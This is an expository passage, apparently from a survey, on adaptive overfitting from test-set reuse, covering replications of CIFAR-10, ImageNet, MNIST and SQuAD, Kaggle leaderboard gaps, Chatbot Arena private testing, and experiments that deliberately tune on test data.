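$$A_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,A_{\text{orig}} - 20.2 \quad \text{(ImageNet)}$$

For ResNet-110, the first line gives 1.69 × 93.5 − 72.7 = 85.3%, and its actual score was 85.2%. A network that scored one point higher on the original test set, 94.5%, should get 87.0% on the new one, a drop of 7.5 points instead of 8.2. The 95% confidence intervals for the two slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, so both slopes are clearly above 1. The 2018 study, with fewer models, found a slope of 1.62.

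### The slope argument

Recht and colleagues inferred from these slopes that reuse did not cause the drops. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If that tuning had mostly fitted the models to those images, their gains would shrink on new images, and the line would have a slope below 1. Instead, each point gained on the original test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one.

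The argument depends on what the slope would have been without any adaptive overfitting. Suppose that the change of distribution alone turns an expected accuracy of A_D into a·A_D + b. Suppose also that the adaptivity gap is c + g·A_S, where c is a part that all models share and g is the rate at which the gap grows as scores rise. Leaving out sampling error in the new test set, the line that researchers observe is

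$$A_{S'} = a(1-g)\,A_S + (b - ac)$$

The shared part, c, affects only the intercept, where nobody can separate it from b. If reuse had inflated every model's score by three points, the slope would be the same as with no inflation. Recht and colleagues write that their results rule out the most dangerous form of adaptive overfitting but not a roughly constant drop, and that testing for such a drop probably requires new data from exactly the original distribution.

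The growing part, g, lowers the slope from a rather than from 1. ImageNet's slope of 1.11 is consistent with an a of 1.11 and a g of zero, but also with an a of 1.23 and a g of 0.1, in which case a tenth of the apparent progress on ImageNet was false.

There is good reason to expect a to be above 1 when the new images are harder and the models are already good. A perfect classifier would score 100% on both sets, so the drop has to shrink as accuracy approaches the top. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this, which they don't claim is the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

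$$A = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, Φ⁻¹(A) falls by the same amount for every classifier. On CIFAR-10, it falls by 0.47 for ResNet-110. The same drop would give the best network 95.3% and random features 72.4%, close to their actual scores of 95.5% and 73.1%. A uniformly harder test set therefore explains nearly the whole pattern without adaptive overfitting, including a slope of about 1.8 between those two models.

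The CIFAR-10 result is therefore reassuring, mainly because the slope is close to what a harder test set would give. The same calculation fits ImageNet less well. If we use AlexNet's scores to estimate how much harder the new images are, PNASNet should have scored 73.7% on them, but it scored 72.2%. The 1.5-point shortfall could come from adaptive overfitting, from new images that vary more in difficulty, or partly from chance.

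### Looking for the cause on CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues tested several other explanations for the CIFAR-10 drop. They judged about 800 of the 10,000 original test images to be near-duplicates of others in the dataset, and most models classify nearly all of these correctly. For a model with 93% accuracy, the near-duplicates add only about 0.6 points to the original test score. Retuning one network's hyperparameters raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to the training data raised accuracy on the other half by only a few tenths of a point.

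They did not find an obvious difference between the two sets of images either. Nine graduate students labelled the images that models found hardest and scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones, on average. Networks trained to tell old images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. The case for a distribution gap on CIFAR-10 therefore depends mostly on ruling out other explanations.

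One of their checks tests for adaptive overfitting more directly than the slope does. They moved the original test images into the training data, held out 10,000 of the training images instead, and retrained three networks. They did this five times with different held-out images. If researchers had fitted the design of these networks to quirks of the original test images, the networks should have done worse on the substitutes. Instead, Wide ResNet scored 95.7% on the original test set and 96.0% to 96.5% on the five substitutes, and the other two networks also scored about the same or slightly better. In a similar check on ImageNet, the share of images for which ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five guesses changed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

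This check can detect inflation that all models share, because it compares images from the same collection. But it covers only four networks, and the substitute images are not completely fresh, since researchers also adjust their methods to fit the training images well. Another problem is that ImageNet's training images come from a wider range of sources than its validation images. Even so, the check suggests that the adaptivity gap of these networks is a fraction of a point, while their scores on the new test sets fell by 4 to 9 points.

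### How image selection changes difficulty

Recht and colleagues showed directly that the choice of images matters for ImageNet. They built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. One used only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the other used the ten images selected most often in each class.

| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
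|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets have correct labels and come from the same website, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them, about the same as the gap between the worst and best of nearly all the networks published after AlexNet. A small change in how annotators filter images can therefore produce a drop as large as the one Recht and colleagues observed. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes the same kind of shift in CIFAR-10.2, a second remake of CIFAR-10 with different annotators.

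The first row is still puzzling. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment. The matched set was supposed to be as easy as the original, and was slightly easier by this measure, but accuracy on it was nearly 12 points lower.

### Bias in the replication itself

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the accuracy drop on the new ImageNet test set to noise in the selection frequencies. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so its measured frequency can be well above or below the share of all workers who would select it.

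If seven out of ten workers selected a Flickr picture and the same share selected an ImageNet picture, the Flickr picture is probably harder. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out unclear pictures, so the ImageNet picture's true selection rate is probably above 70%. The Flickr pool is unfiltered and contains many unclear pictures, so the Flickr picture's true rate is probably below 70%. Matching the two therefore adds a harder picture to the new test set. This is selection bias again, but in the choice of images instead of classifiers.

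Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of the effect in a simplified model. If n workers rate each picture, the matched set is a mixture in which a fraction n/(n + α + β) follows the intended distribution of true selection frequencies and the rest follows that of the unfiltered pool. The constants α and β describe the shape of the pool's distribution. If both are 2, as in their illustration, ten workers per picture give a set in which 71% follows the intended distribution and 29% follows the pool's. More workers reduce the bias, but no finite number removes it completely.

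They then had 40 workers rate each image in ImageNetV2 and in part of the original set. The new images had previously had a slightly higher average selection frequency, but now they averaged 80.7% and the original images 85.2%. Both figures rose, probably because working conditions differed somewhat, with changes such as higher pay and stricter requirements for workers. But they also found the bias in the original ratings. When they rebuilt the matched set using only five of the ten ratings per image, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was causing the drop.

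The remaining step was to estimate how models would score if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting the images by the new ratings reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but some bias remained because even 40 ratings are noisy. A standard statistical correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and an explicit model of the noise reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

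About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore come from a distribution gap that the replication introduced by accident. The other 3.6 points may include adaptive overfitting, but Engstrom and colleagues could not separate it from other differences between the image sets. They name two differences they did not correct for. Some workers select pictures more readily than others, which adds noise. The original images had also passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart, while the new ones had passed only the second.

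The correction also lowers the slope in their sample of models from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09 either way. Progress on ImageNet still carries over about fully to the new images, but the slope is no longer clearly above 1, and a value of 0.95 would also fit the data. Their work strengthens the original case by leaving much less of the drop for adaptive overfitting to explain, but weakens it by removing the evidence that later ImageNet models had an increasing advantage.

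### The lost MNIST digits

The best data for such a test would come from the original collection and have stayed hidden. By accident, such data exist for MNIST, a handwritten-digit benchmark in use since 1994. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered them by reprocessing the source images, adjusting their procedure until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel. LeNet-5, a classic digit-recognition network, had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test digits and 0.81% on the reconstructed versions of the same digits, so the reconstruction itself makes no real difference.

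On the recovered digits, error rates were slightly higher for every method.

| Method | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

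Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" is real but much milder than people had feared. Even this may overstate the effect of reusing the test set. The nearest-neighbours method labels a digit by looking at the k most similar training digits. It has almost nothing to tune except k, yet its error rose by 0.24 points, nearly as much as LeNet-5's. A more likely reason that every method's error rose is that the official 10,000 test digits are slightly easy. They are not a random sample of the 60,000, since 48 Census Bureau employees with unusually clean handwriting wrote almost half of the 10,000.

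The order of the methods hardly changed. The best value of k and the best settings of the support vector machine were the same on the official and recovered digits. For the network with one hidden layer, the best size changed from 700 units to 1,100, but the sizes in that range had not differed significantly.

Yadav and Bottou explain the stable order by the fact that researchers compare methods on the same digits. Suppose one classifier gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong. Taken separately, their error rates are 2.0% and 1.7%, each uncertain by about 0.3 points, so the difference could be chance. But only the digits on which one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If n₁₂ is the number that only the first gets wrong and n₂₁ the number that only the second gets wrong, the standard error of the difference, counted in digits, is about

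$$\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

With 40 such digits against 10, the difference is 30, more than four times its standard error of 7.1, so the second classifier is better. Yadav and Bottou calculate that this conclusion would still hold if it were one of 4,545 comparisons, whereas after 50 experiments the uncertainty in a single error rate grows to half a point. Their correction assumes that researchers plan the comparisons in advance, so adaptive research has less protection than these numbers suggest. The calculation still shows why reusing a test set can distort scores long before it distorts rankings.

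### New questions for SQuAD

These tests all involve images, but Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on language in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, a model gets a Wikipedia passage and a question, and has to pick out the words in the passage that answer the question. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the answers people gave. The official test set of 9,533 questions is hidden, so researchers submit their models to a server that returns scores.

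Miller and colleagues drew 48 new articles from the original authors' list, took the text as it stood in mid-2016, and paid crowdworkers to write questions under nearly the same instructions. They ended up with 7,938 questions. Because the server keeps every submission, they could run over 100 leaderboard models exactly as submitted. Scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average. They report no evidence of adaptive overfitting.

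The slope, however, was 0.92. By the reasoning that Recht and colleagues applied to images, adaptive overfitting should produce a slope below 1. An early model, AllenNLP BiDAF, fell by 0.7 points, from 77.2 to 76.5, while the best one, XLNet, fell by 2.7, from 95.1 to 92.3 (the scores are rounded). But the authors also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their average fell by 2.7 points too, from 95.1 to 92.4. Their answers had not been adapted to the test set, so the new questions are probably a little harder to score highly on. Questions about the same article are not independent, so the estimate is also less precise than it would be with 7,938 independent questions.

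Miller and colleagues built three more test sets the same way from other kinds of text, and these are useful for judging the slope argument.

| Source of the new passages | Average drop in F1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 1.36 |

Every row has the same models and original scores, so the amount of any adaptive overfitting to the original questions is also the same. Yet the slope rises from below 1 to well above 1 as the new text gets harder. So the slope of 1.36 on Amazon reviews is not evidence that the models were free of adaptive overfitting, and the same caution applies to the slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10.

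Another comparison uses no new data. SQuAD also has a development set of 10,570 questions with public answers, which researchers use heavily to choose between models. If this had inflated the development scores much, the models would score lower on the hidden test set. The two scores match closely, with a slope of 0.97, for all but three models, which their developers had trained on the development set.

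### Rankings and absolute scores

Reused test sets still rank models well, and this finding has held up best. On CIFAR-10, none of the 34 models moved more than four places. On ImageNet, PNASNet fell from first to third, but its new score equals the new leader's to one decimal place. Later writers tend to cite this result. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the order of ImageNet models on new data "remarkably consistent" with the original order. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* attributes most of the lost accuracy to distribution shift.

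This stability is easier to achieve when models differ a lot. The CIFAR-10 models span 15 points and the ImageNet models about 60, so their overall order was unlikely to change much. CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images, so a score on it is uncertain by about a point either way, which is more than the difference between many neighbouring models. Some small gains carry over. Recht and colleagues found in 2018 that adding a training technique called Cutout to one network raised its accuracy by only 0.12 points on the original CIFAR-10 test set and by about 1.5 on the new one. But in general the new test sets are too small to confirm the order of models that are nearly tied.

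None of these studies showed that the adaptivity gap is zero. The gap appears to be small on CIFAR-10's substitute test sets, the MNIST digits and SQuAD's development set, where the comparison is cleanest. On ImageNetV2 it could be as large as a few points. All the original test sets had between about 9,500 and 50,000 examples, and at that size even a deliberate attack gains little without thousands of submissions. Recht and colleagues suggest that makers of future benchmarks settle the question by collecting a second test set at the same time as the first and keeping it hidden for several years.

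## Kaggle competitions and public leaderboards

Models scored lower on the new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but this may be because the new images are harder than the originals rather than because of overfitting. Kaggle contests mostly avoid this problem, because the organiser usually splits one test set at random into public and private parts, so both come from the same distribution. If tuning to the public scores inflates them, the private scores should be lower.

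Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private leaderboard scores for 120 Kaggle contests and found little overfitting. But nearly all the clear evidence comes from contests with large test sets. Contests with small test sets are fewer, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Three ways of looking for a gap

Kaggle publishes records of past submissions. Roelofs and colleagues took the classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions and kept those that used one of the five scoring rules found in at least ten contests. This left 120 contests, 34 of which used plain accuracy. Contestants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which examples are public, so every submission has both a public and a private score. The public score minus the private score estimates the submission's adaptivity gap, with some sampling error from each score.

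For the accuracy contests, "A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" first plotted private against public accuracy for every submission. The two rose together, and in 33 of the 34 contests a line fitted to the submissions was close to the diagonal where the two are equal. If contestants had mostly been fitting the public examples, private scores would have stalled while public scores kept rising.

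They then looked only at the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores, which contestants had probably tuned the most. These results were more mixed. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, where the best accuracies were around 55%, the top submissions scored about one point lower on the private part. In a speech recognition contest they scored about one point higher, which adaptive overfitting can't explain. That contest had only 3,171 public examples, so chance alone could shift its scores by a point.

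Last, they tested whether chance could explain the gaps. They took each submission's total number of mistakes on the whole test set and calculated how often a random split would put the two scores at least as far apart as they were. Without overfitting, these probabilities (p-values) should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In most of the four contests with the most submissions, too many were close to 0. The p-values were smallest for the top 10% of submissions and largest for each team's first submission, the order that adaptive overfitting would produce.

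But even a small gap can produce a tiny p-value. The Allstate contest had 59,657 public and 139,199 private examples, so at 55% accuracy the difference between the two scores has a standard error of only 0.24 points. A gap of one point is about four standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. The calculation also treats each submission as if it had its own random split, but all submissions to a contest share one split, and many come from the same standard software and make similar mistakes. If the public part happens to be slightly easy for one of these, it will be for most of them.

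Adaptive overfitting probably occurred in some of these contests. It amounted to about a point among the best submissions, and Roelofs and colleagues judge that it didn't change which submissions ranked near the top.

### The five exceptions

Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the difference between public and private scores over all submissions to each accuracy contest. Most averages were within two points of zero, with about as many above zero as below. In five contests, public scores averaged more than two points higher than private scores. The sizes and causes below come from the paper's appendix.

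| Contest | Public examples | Private examples | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | Split not random |
| DecMeg2014 (brain recordings) | 1,745 | 2,313 | Split not random, data from 7 people |
| PadhAI text detection | 90 | 210 | Small test set |
| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Review sentiment (Light) | 400 | 100 | Small test set |

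The robot contest had the largest gap. Its data were recordings from motion sensors, and the floor sloped in some places, which made the robot's orientation an unintended clue to the answer. The organisers cut the recordings into short pieces and assigned separate pieces to the public and private parts of the test set, and contestants could exploit the resulting difference. In the brain-recording contest, the 4,058 test examples came from only seven people, so the effective size of the test set was far smaller than 4,058.

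Roelofs and colleagues don't count any of the five as adaptive overfitting. Two had splits that weren't random, so a difference in distribution could explain them. The other three had small test sets, which make both scores noisy and make it easier to work out which examples are public. They add that the gap shrank among the very best submissions. This is their best argument, because if adaptive overfitting were the cause, the most heavily tuned submissions should have the largest gaps.

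The noise argument is also reasonable. With 90 public and 210 private examples and an accuracy of 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 5 points. Averaging over a thousand submissions barely reduces this, because they all share the same split. But chance should push the public score down as often as up, so chance alone would make the public score higher in all three contests only one time in eight. That is weak evidence of overfitting, and the appendix itself lists small test sets among the possible causes of overfitting, so these three contests are better described as undecided.

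Once they are set aside, the conclusion that reusing test data did little harm rests mainly on contests with thousands of test examples or more.

### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum test set for protection against adaptive overfitting, and they say that a reliable recommendation would need broader study. Sorting the accuracy contests by the sizes in their appendix shows what the figure rests on. (Two contests have no known size.)

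| Test examples, public and private together | Contests | Contests with a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 8 | 2 |
| 10,000 or more | 19 | 0 |

All five exceptions had fewer than 10,000 test examples. But the two in the middle row are the robot and brain-recording contests, whose splits weren't random. No contest with a random split and more than 1,000 test examples had a large gap, so the data would support a threshold of about 1,000 nearly as well, at least for gaps of more than two points.

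The figure also combines the public and private parts, although contestants can overfit only to the public part, whose scores they see. One contest, based on CIFAR-10, counts as having 10,000 examples, but only 300 were public. It had 1,634 submissions and no large gap between public and private scores. Two of the smallest contests also had no large gap, one on customers leaving a telecoms company, with 180 public examples, and one on the sentiment of reviews, with 50. A small test set therefore doesn't guarantee a large gap. But with 50 examples in each part and 80% accuracy, chance alone moves the difference by about 8 points, which can hide a gap as easily as create one.

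One contest could change this picture, but the size of its test set is uncertain. "Can we predict voting outcomes?", competition 5275, had 35,247 submissions, the most of any accuracy contest. The main text of the paper lists 249,344 public examples and almost as many private ones, but the appendix lists 696 of each. One of the four plots of the largest contests shows scatter around the diagonal, which would fit 696 examples, though that plot could be of the speech contest instead. According to the caption, the error bars in those plots are smaller than the dots, which fits the larger number.

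If the larger number is right, the contest is strong evidence that reuse did no harm there, but it has no bearing on small test sets. Its p-values were close to evenly spread, and at 70% accuracy, for example, the standard error of the public-private difference would be 0.13 points, so even half a point of overfitting would have been detectable. If 696 is right, contestants made about 50 submissions for every public example without producing a large gap between public and private scores. That would be the study's most encouraging result for small benchmarks, but the standard error would be 2.5 points, too large to detect an inflation of one or two points.

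### Contests with other scoring rules

The remaining 86 contests used four other scoring rules and showed a similar overall pattern. Kaggle's records for these contests lack the detail needed to calculate error bars, so Roelofs and colleagues judged the plots by eye. The appendix names 14 exceptions to the pattern. In most of them, the split wasn't random, contestants knew which examples were public, or the organisers released the test data in stages. Two others involved brain data from only 58 and 10 people.

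Some contests that are not on the list of exceptions had many submissions per public test example. The Statoil/C-CORE Iceberg Classifier Challenge had 42,936 submissions and 674 public examples, or 64 submissions per example. The StumbleUpon Evergreen Classification Challenge had 7,509 submissions and 634 public examples. An attacker who could pool that many scores would learn almost everything about such a test set. The contestants evidently didn't behave that way. Each team made only a share of the submissions, and most teams were presumably trying to build a better model. Still, an inspection by eye could miss a modest gap, so these contests rule out little more than a collapse.

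### Tuning to the leaderboard

Average overfitting can be low even when a few teams overfit badly. A well-known example comes from the 2014 Higgs Boson Machine Learning challenge, in which nearly 2,000 people competed to pick out simulated particle collisions that produced a Higgs boson. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020) recount in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* that Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

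The scoring rule probably made this easier. Contestants selected the collisions they thought most likely to be Higgs events, and the score was roughly

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{b}}$$

where s is the weighted number of true Higgs events among those selected and b the weighted number of others. Collisions that a contestant doesn't select have no effect, so the score depends on fewer examples than the size of the test set suggests. Plotted against how many events the team selected, its public score had a sharp peak that was missing from the private curve. The winner, Gabor Melis, had a flatter public curve and put his success down to careful cross-validation, which means estimating performance by repeatedly holding out parts of the training data. When researchers redrew the private test set at random many times, his first place was secure, while second and third could have swapped. So one team clearly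 overfitted, and the contest still found a deserving winner.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) describes the M5 forecasting contest, in which contestants predicted daily sales of Walmart products for two successive periods, with feedback only on the first. Many top teams multiplied their forecasts by factors such as 1.02 or 1.05, because this improved their public scores and sales had always risen in June. In June 2016, the usual rise did not occur. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, and others that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. Although the leaderboard encouraged contestants to trust a pattern that was about to end, this is not a clean case of adaptive overfitting, since the multipliers would probably have worked on fresh data from the first period.

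Bönisch and Losaria also looked at 15 years of Kaggle contests together. For a contest with N participants, they calculate

$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\text{public}_i-\text{private}_i|}{\max(\text{public})-\min(\text{public})}$$

and report that the result is about 5–10% on average. If public accuracies ran from 50% to 90%, a value of 5% would mean that a typical score moved by two points. They read this as a sign that Kaggle models generalise well. It is a poor measure of overfitting, though. The formula ignores whether scores went up or down, so plain sampling error raises it just as overfitting does. One terrible submission widens the range of public scores and makes everyone else's change look smaller. The average also includes contests like Optiver's, where the private scores came from later stock prices and a distribution gap was part of the design.

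Outside Kaggle, the search benchmark MS MARCO ranks systems by how well they find relevant documents for 5,793 public queries. As a check, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, had every submitted system also answer 45 private queries that didn't count towards the leaderboard. The leading system came first in 91% of 1,000 trials in which they redrew the public queries at random, but on the private queries its average rank was fourth by the official measure and third by another. With a more thorough set of relevance labels, it came fifth and sixth.

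Forty-five queries are too few to show that the top system fell from first to fourth because of overfitting. Sampling error is about 11 times as large on 45 queries as on 5,793, so the best system could easily lose a few places by chance. The private queries also came from a separate evaluation whose organisers had removed the easiest and hardest ones. Craswell and colleagues point out that the institution behind the top system had submitted only twice, while the three most frequent submitters had submitted 12, 11 and 7 times. They don't think a system that reached first place only through overfitting would have stayed in the top five of forty.

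They are more worried about overfitting by the field as a whole. Groups share code and ideas, many of them submit slight variations on the same solution, and one scores well by luck. Someone may then combine the approaches that scored best on these same queries. MS MARCO limits each group to two submissions a month, but that does little to prevent overfitting across groups.

### Medical contests with few patients

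Medical imaging datasets often contain only hundreds or thousands of patients, which makes the field a good place to look for overfitting to small test sets. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, examined eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle. They measured how much the gap between public and private scores varied across models and compared this "evaluation noise" with the winner's lead over a model at the edge of the top 10%.

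In five of the eight contests, the noise was larger than the winner's lead. The winning model may have been no better than dozens of others, and public scores were a poor guide to small differences in quality. In a sixth contest, on outlining collapsed lungs in X-rays, private scores were systematically lower than public ones, by more than the winner's lead. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this an overfit, but note that a difference between the two datasets can also cause a systematic shift. The winner's lead exceeded the noise only in the other two contests, on COVID-19 and on outlining nerves.

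Noise was the most common problem in these contests, and it affects rankings even if nobody overfits. Varoquaux and Cheplygina also warn of adaptive overfitting, which they call "overfitting by observer", and cite a demonstration that it can produce better-than-chance scores on random data. A contest with a private test set will expose this overfitting, but most published studies have no such set. Varoquaux and Cheplygina advise test sets of at least several hundred examples, and ideally thousands, fewer than the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues suggest.

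In one contest with a more dramatic result, contestants used scans of throat cancers to predict whether the virus HPV was involved. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* reports that the team in first place on the public leaderboard had a perfect score of 1.0 but finished last on the private one with 0.52. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting. The main alternative seems to be luck, since scores on very few patients can be extreme by chance.

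In a lung cancer contest with 198 patients in its public test set, one participant worked out every public label from the scores alone and shared the method, after which several others got perfect scores, according to *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*. The leaderboard showed an error measure to five decimal places, which is precise enough for a contestant who predicts a different probability for each of several patients to work out which of them have cancer. Blum and Hardt's warning about overly exact scores therefore applies to real contests. Poor public scores were also misleading, since two of the final top ten models had done worse than random guessing on the public patients.

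Contests with small samples don't always produce an impressive leading submission. In a brain tumour contest with about 310 samples, Bönisch and Losaria report an unusually large gap between public and private scores, but the scores were also nearly indistinguishable from those of random submissions, so there was hardly any real skill to rank. Unlike most contests in Roelofs and colleagues' study, contests like this combine large noise with small true differences between models.

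### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models that has no fixed test set. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into scores by estimating each model's strength from which opponents it beat and how strong they were. New votes arrive constantly, which should make the leaderboard hard to overfit, but a company can still get an inflated score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best.

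*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of their models privately on Chatbot Arena. Using votes collected from the site, the researchers identified 27 private models that Meta tested before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after finding that the site showed users a Cohere model less often than its rivals.

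They also tested the advantage directly by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The first pair shows how much noise a company can select on. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. Two identical models would then differ by about 11 points on average, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable. The best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, if their errors were independent. The two versions in the second pair, by contrast, may really differ in quality. If so, publishing the better one is partly an honest improvement, although a company that is allowed to test only one version doesn't get the same chance.

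Much of the dispute about the size of the effect comes from this distinction. Singh and colleagues simulated companies that test many versions of varying quality. They give the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so neither figure is reliable. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply from LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, simulated identical versions instead. It reports negligible differences even among 50 of them and puts the effect at a tenth of the claimed size. It also objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. Simulating identical versions is the right way to test for inflation from noise, but it leaves out the advantage of choosing among models that really differ.

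LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also argues, correctly, that the bias fades quickly as new votes come in. If the chosen model starts out 20 points too high, its combined score will be about 10 points too high once it has received as many new votes as it had during testing, and about 2 points too high after nine times as many. Repeated scoring doesn't reduce the bias on a fixed test set, because the same model gets the same inflated result on the same examples. But LMArena had been announcing models after 2,000 votes counted from the start of testing, so the score still included some of the selected votes when it got the most attention. LMArena also said it would explicitly state that every company may test several versions.

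Singh and colleagues also raise the concern that companies whose models appear often on the site collect many of its prompts and can train on them. In an experiment, replacing 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The change brought little benefit on other tasks. Training of this kind targets a benchmark's distribution, which is different from adaptive overfitting, and fresh votes from the same users would not reveal it.

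Selection bias inflates the top scores even on leaderboards without private testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this inflation for language model benchmarks by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and ranking the models again. It analyzes 13 increases in the top score, with a median of 0.8 percentage points. Seven of them were smaller than the estimated inflation. Private benchmarks have the same bias.

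## Experiments that tune on the test set on purpose

Kaggle records and public leaderboards show what competitors submitted, but not what they would have submitted without ever seeing a test score. An experiment can make that comparison. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and deliberately tuned on the test data. This raised test accuracy by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by one to two points on datasets with only 500 to 750 test examples. The models' ranking hardly changed, as long as the researchers tuned all of them the same way.

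The practice also occurs outside such experiments. The RoBERTa paper, for example, selected the version of its language model that scored best on the development data of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and reported that version's score on the same data.

### One pool of models, two ways to choose

Each run of the experiment has four steps:

1. Draw a training set by sampling from the dataset with replacement until it is as large as the dataset. This leaves out about 37% of the examples. Split these at random into a validation half and a test half.
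2. Draw 30 configurations at random. A configuration sets the learning rate and other hyperparameters, including the random seed for the network's initial weights.
3. Train one model with each configuration and record its accuracy on both halves.
4. From these 30 models, pick the one with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy.

Fregonara and colleagues did 30 runs for each of eight architectures on five datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small synthetic relative of MNIST) and three GLUE tasks. In the GLUE tasks, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

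Write λ_val for the configuration with the best validation accuracy and λ_test for the one with the best test accuracy. The gap is the difference between their accuracies on the test half:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{test}}(\lambda_{\text{test}}) - A_{\text{test}}(\lambda_{\text{val}})$$

Here is a run with invented numbers and only four configurations. Each half has 750 examples, as in MRPC.

| Configuration | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
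|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| B | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| C | 84.8% | 86.0% |
| D | 82.8% | 83.6% |

A researcher who tunes on validation data picks B and reports its test accuracy, 84.8%. One who tunes on test data picks C and reports 86.0%. The gap is 1.2 points, or nine test examples. If B also had the highest test accuracy, both researchers would pick it and the gap would be zero. The gap can never be negative, because the second researcher always picks the highest test score in the pool.

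This differs from the adaptivity gap, which compares a score with the expected score on fresh data, but the two should agree on average. The validation and test halves are interchangeable, so choosing by either one gives equally good models on average. B's test score is an unbiased estimate of how good such a model is, because the test half wasn't used to pick B. The average amount by which the test-tuned score exceeds B's test score is therefore the inflation from tuning on the test set.

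### Larger gaps on smaller test sets

The table shows the gap on each dataset in percentage points. Each standard error is for a single accuracy score and is calculated from the size of the test half and that dataset's average accuracy.

| Dataset | Test examples | Gap by architecture | Average gap | Standard error | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 48.3% |
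| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 20.0% |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 12.9% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.13 | 1.80 | 41.2% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.80 | 2.07 | 25.8% |

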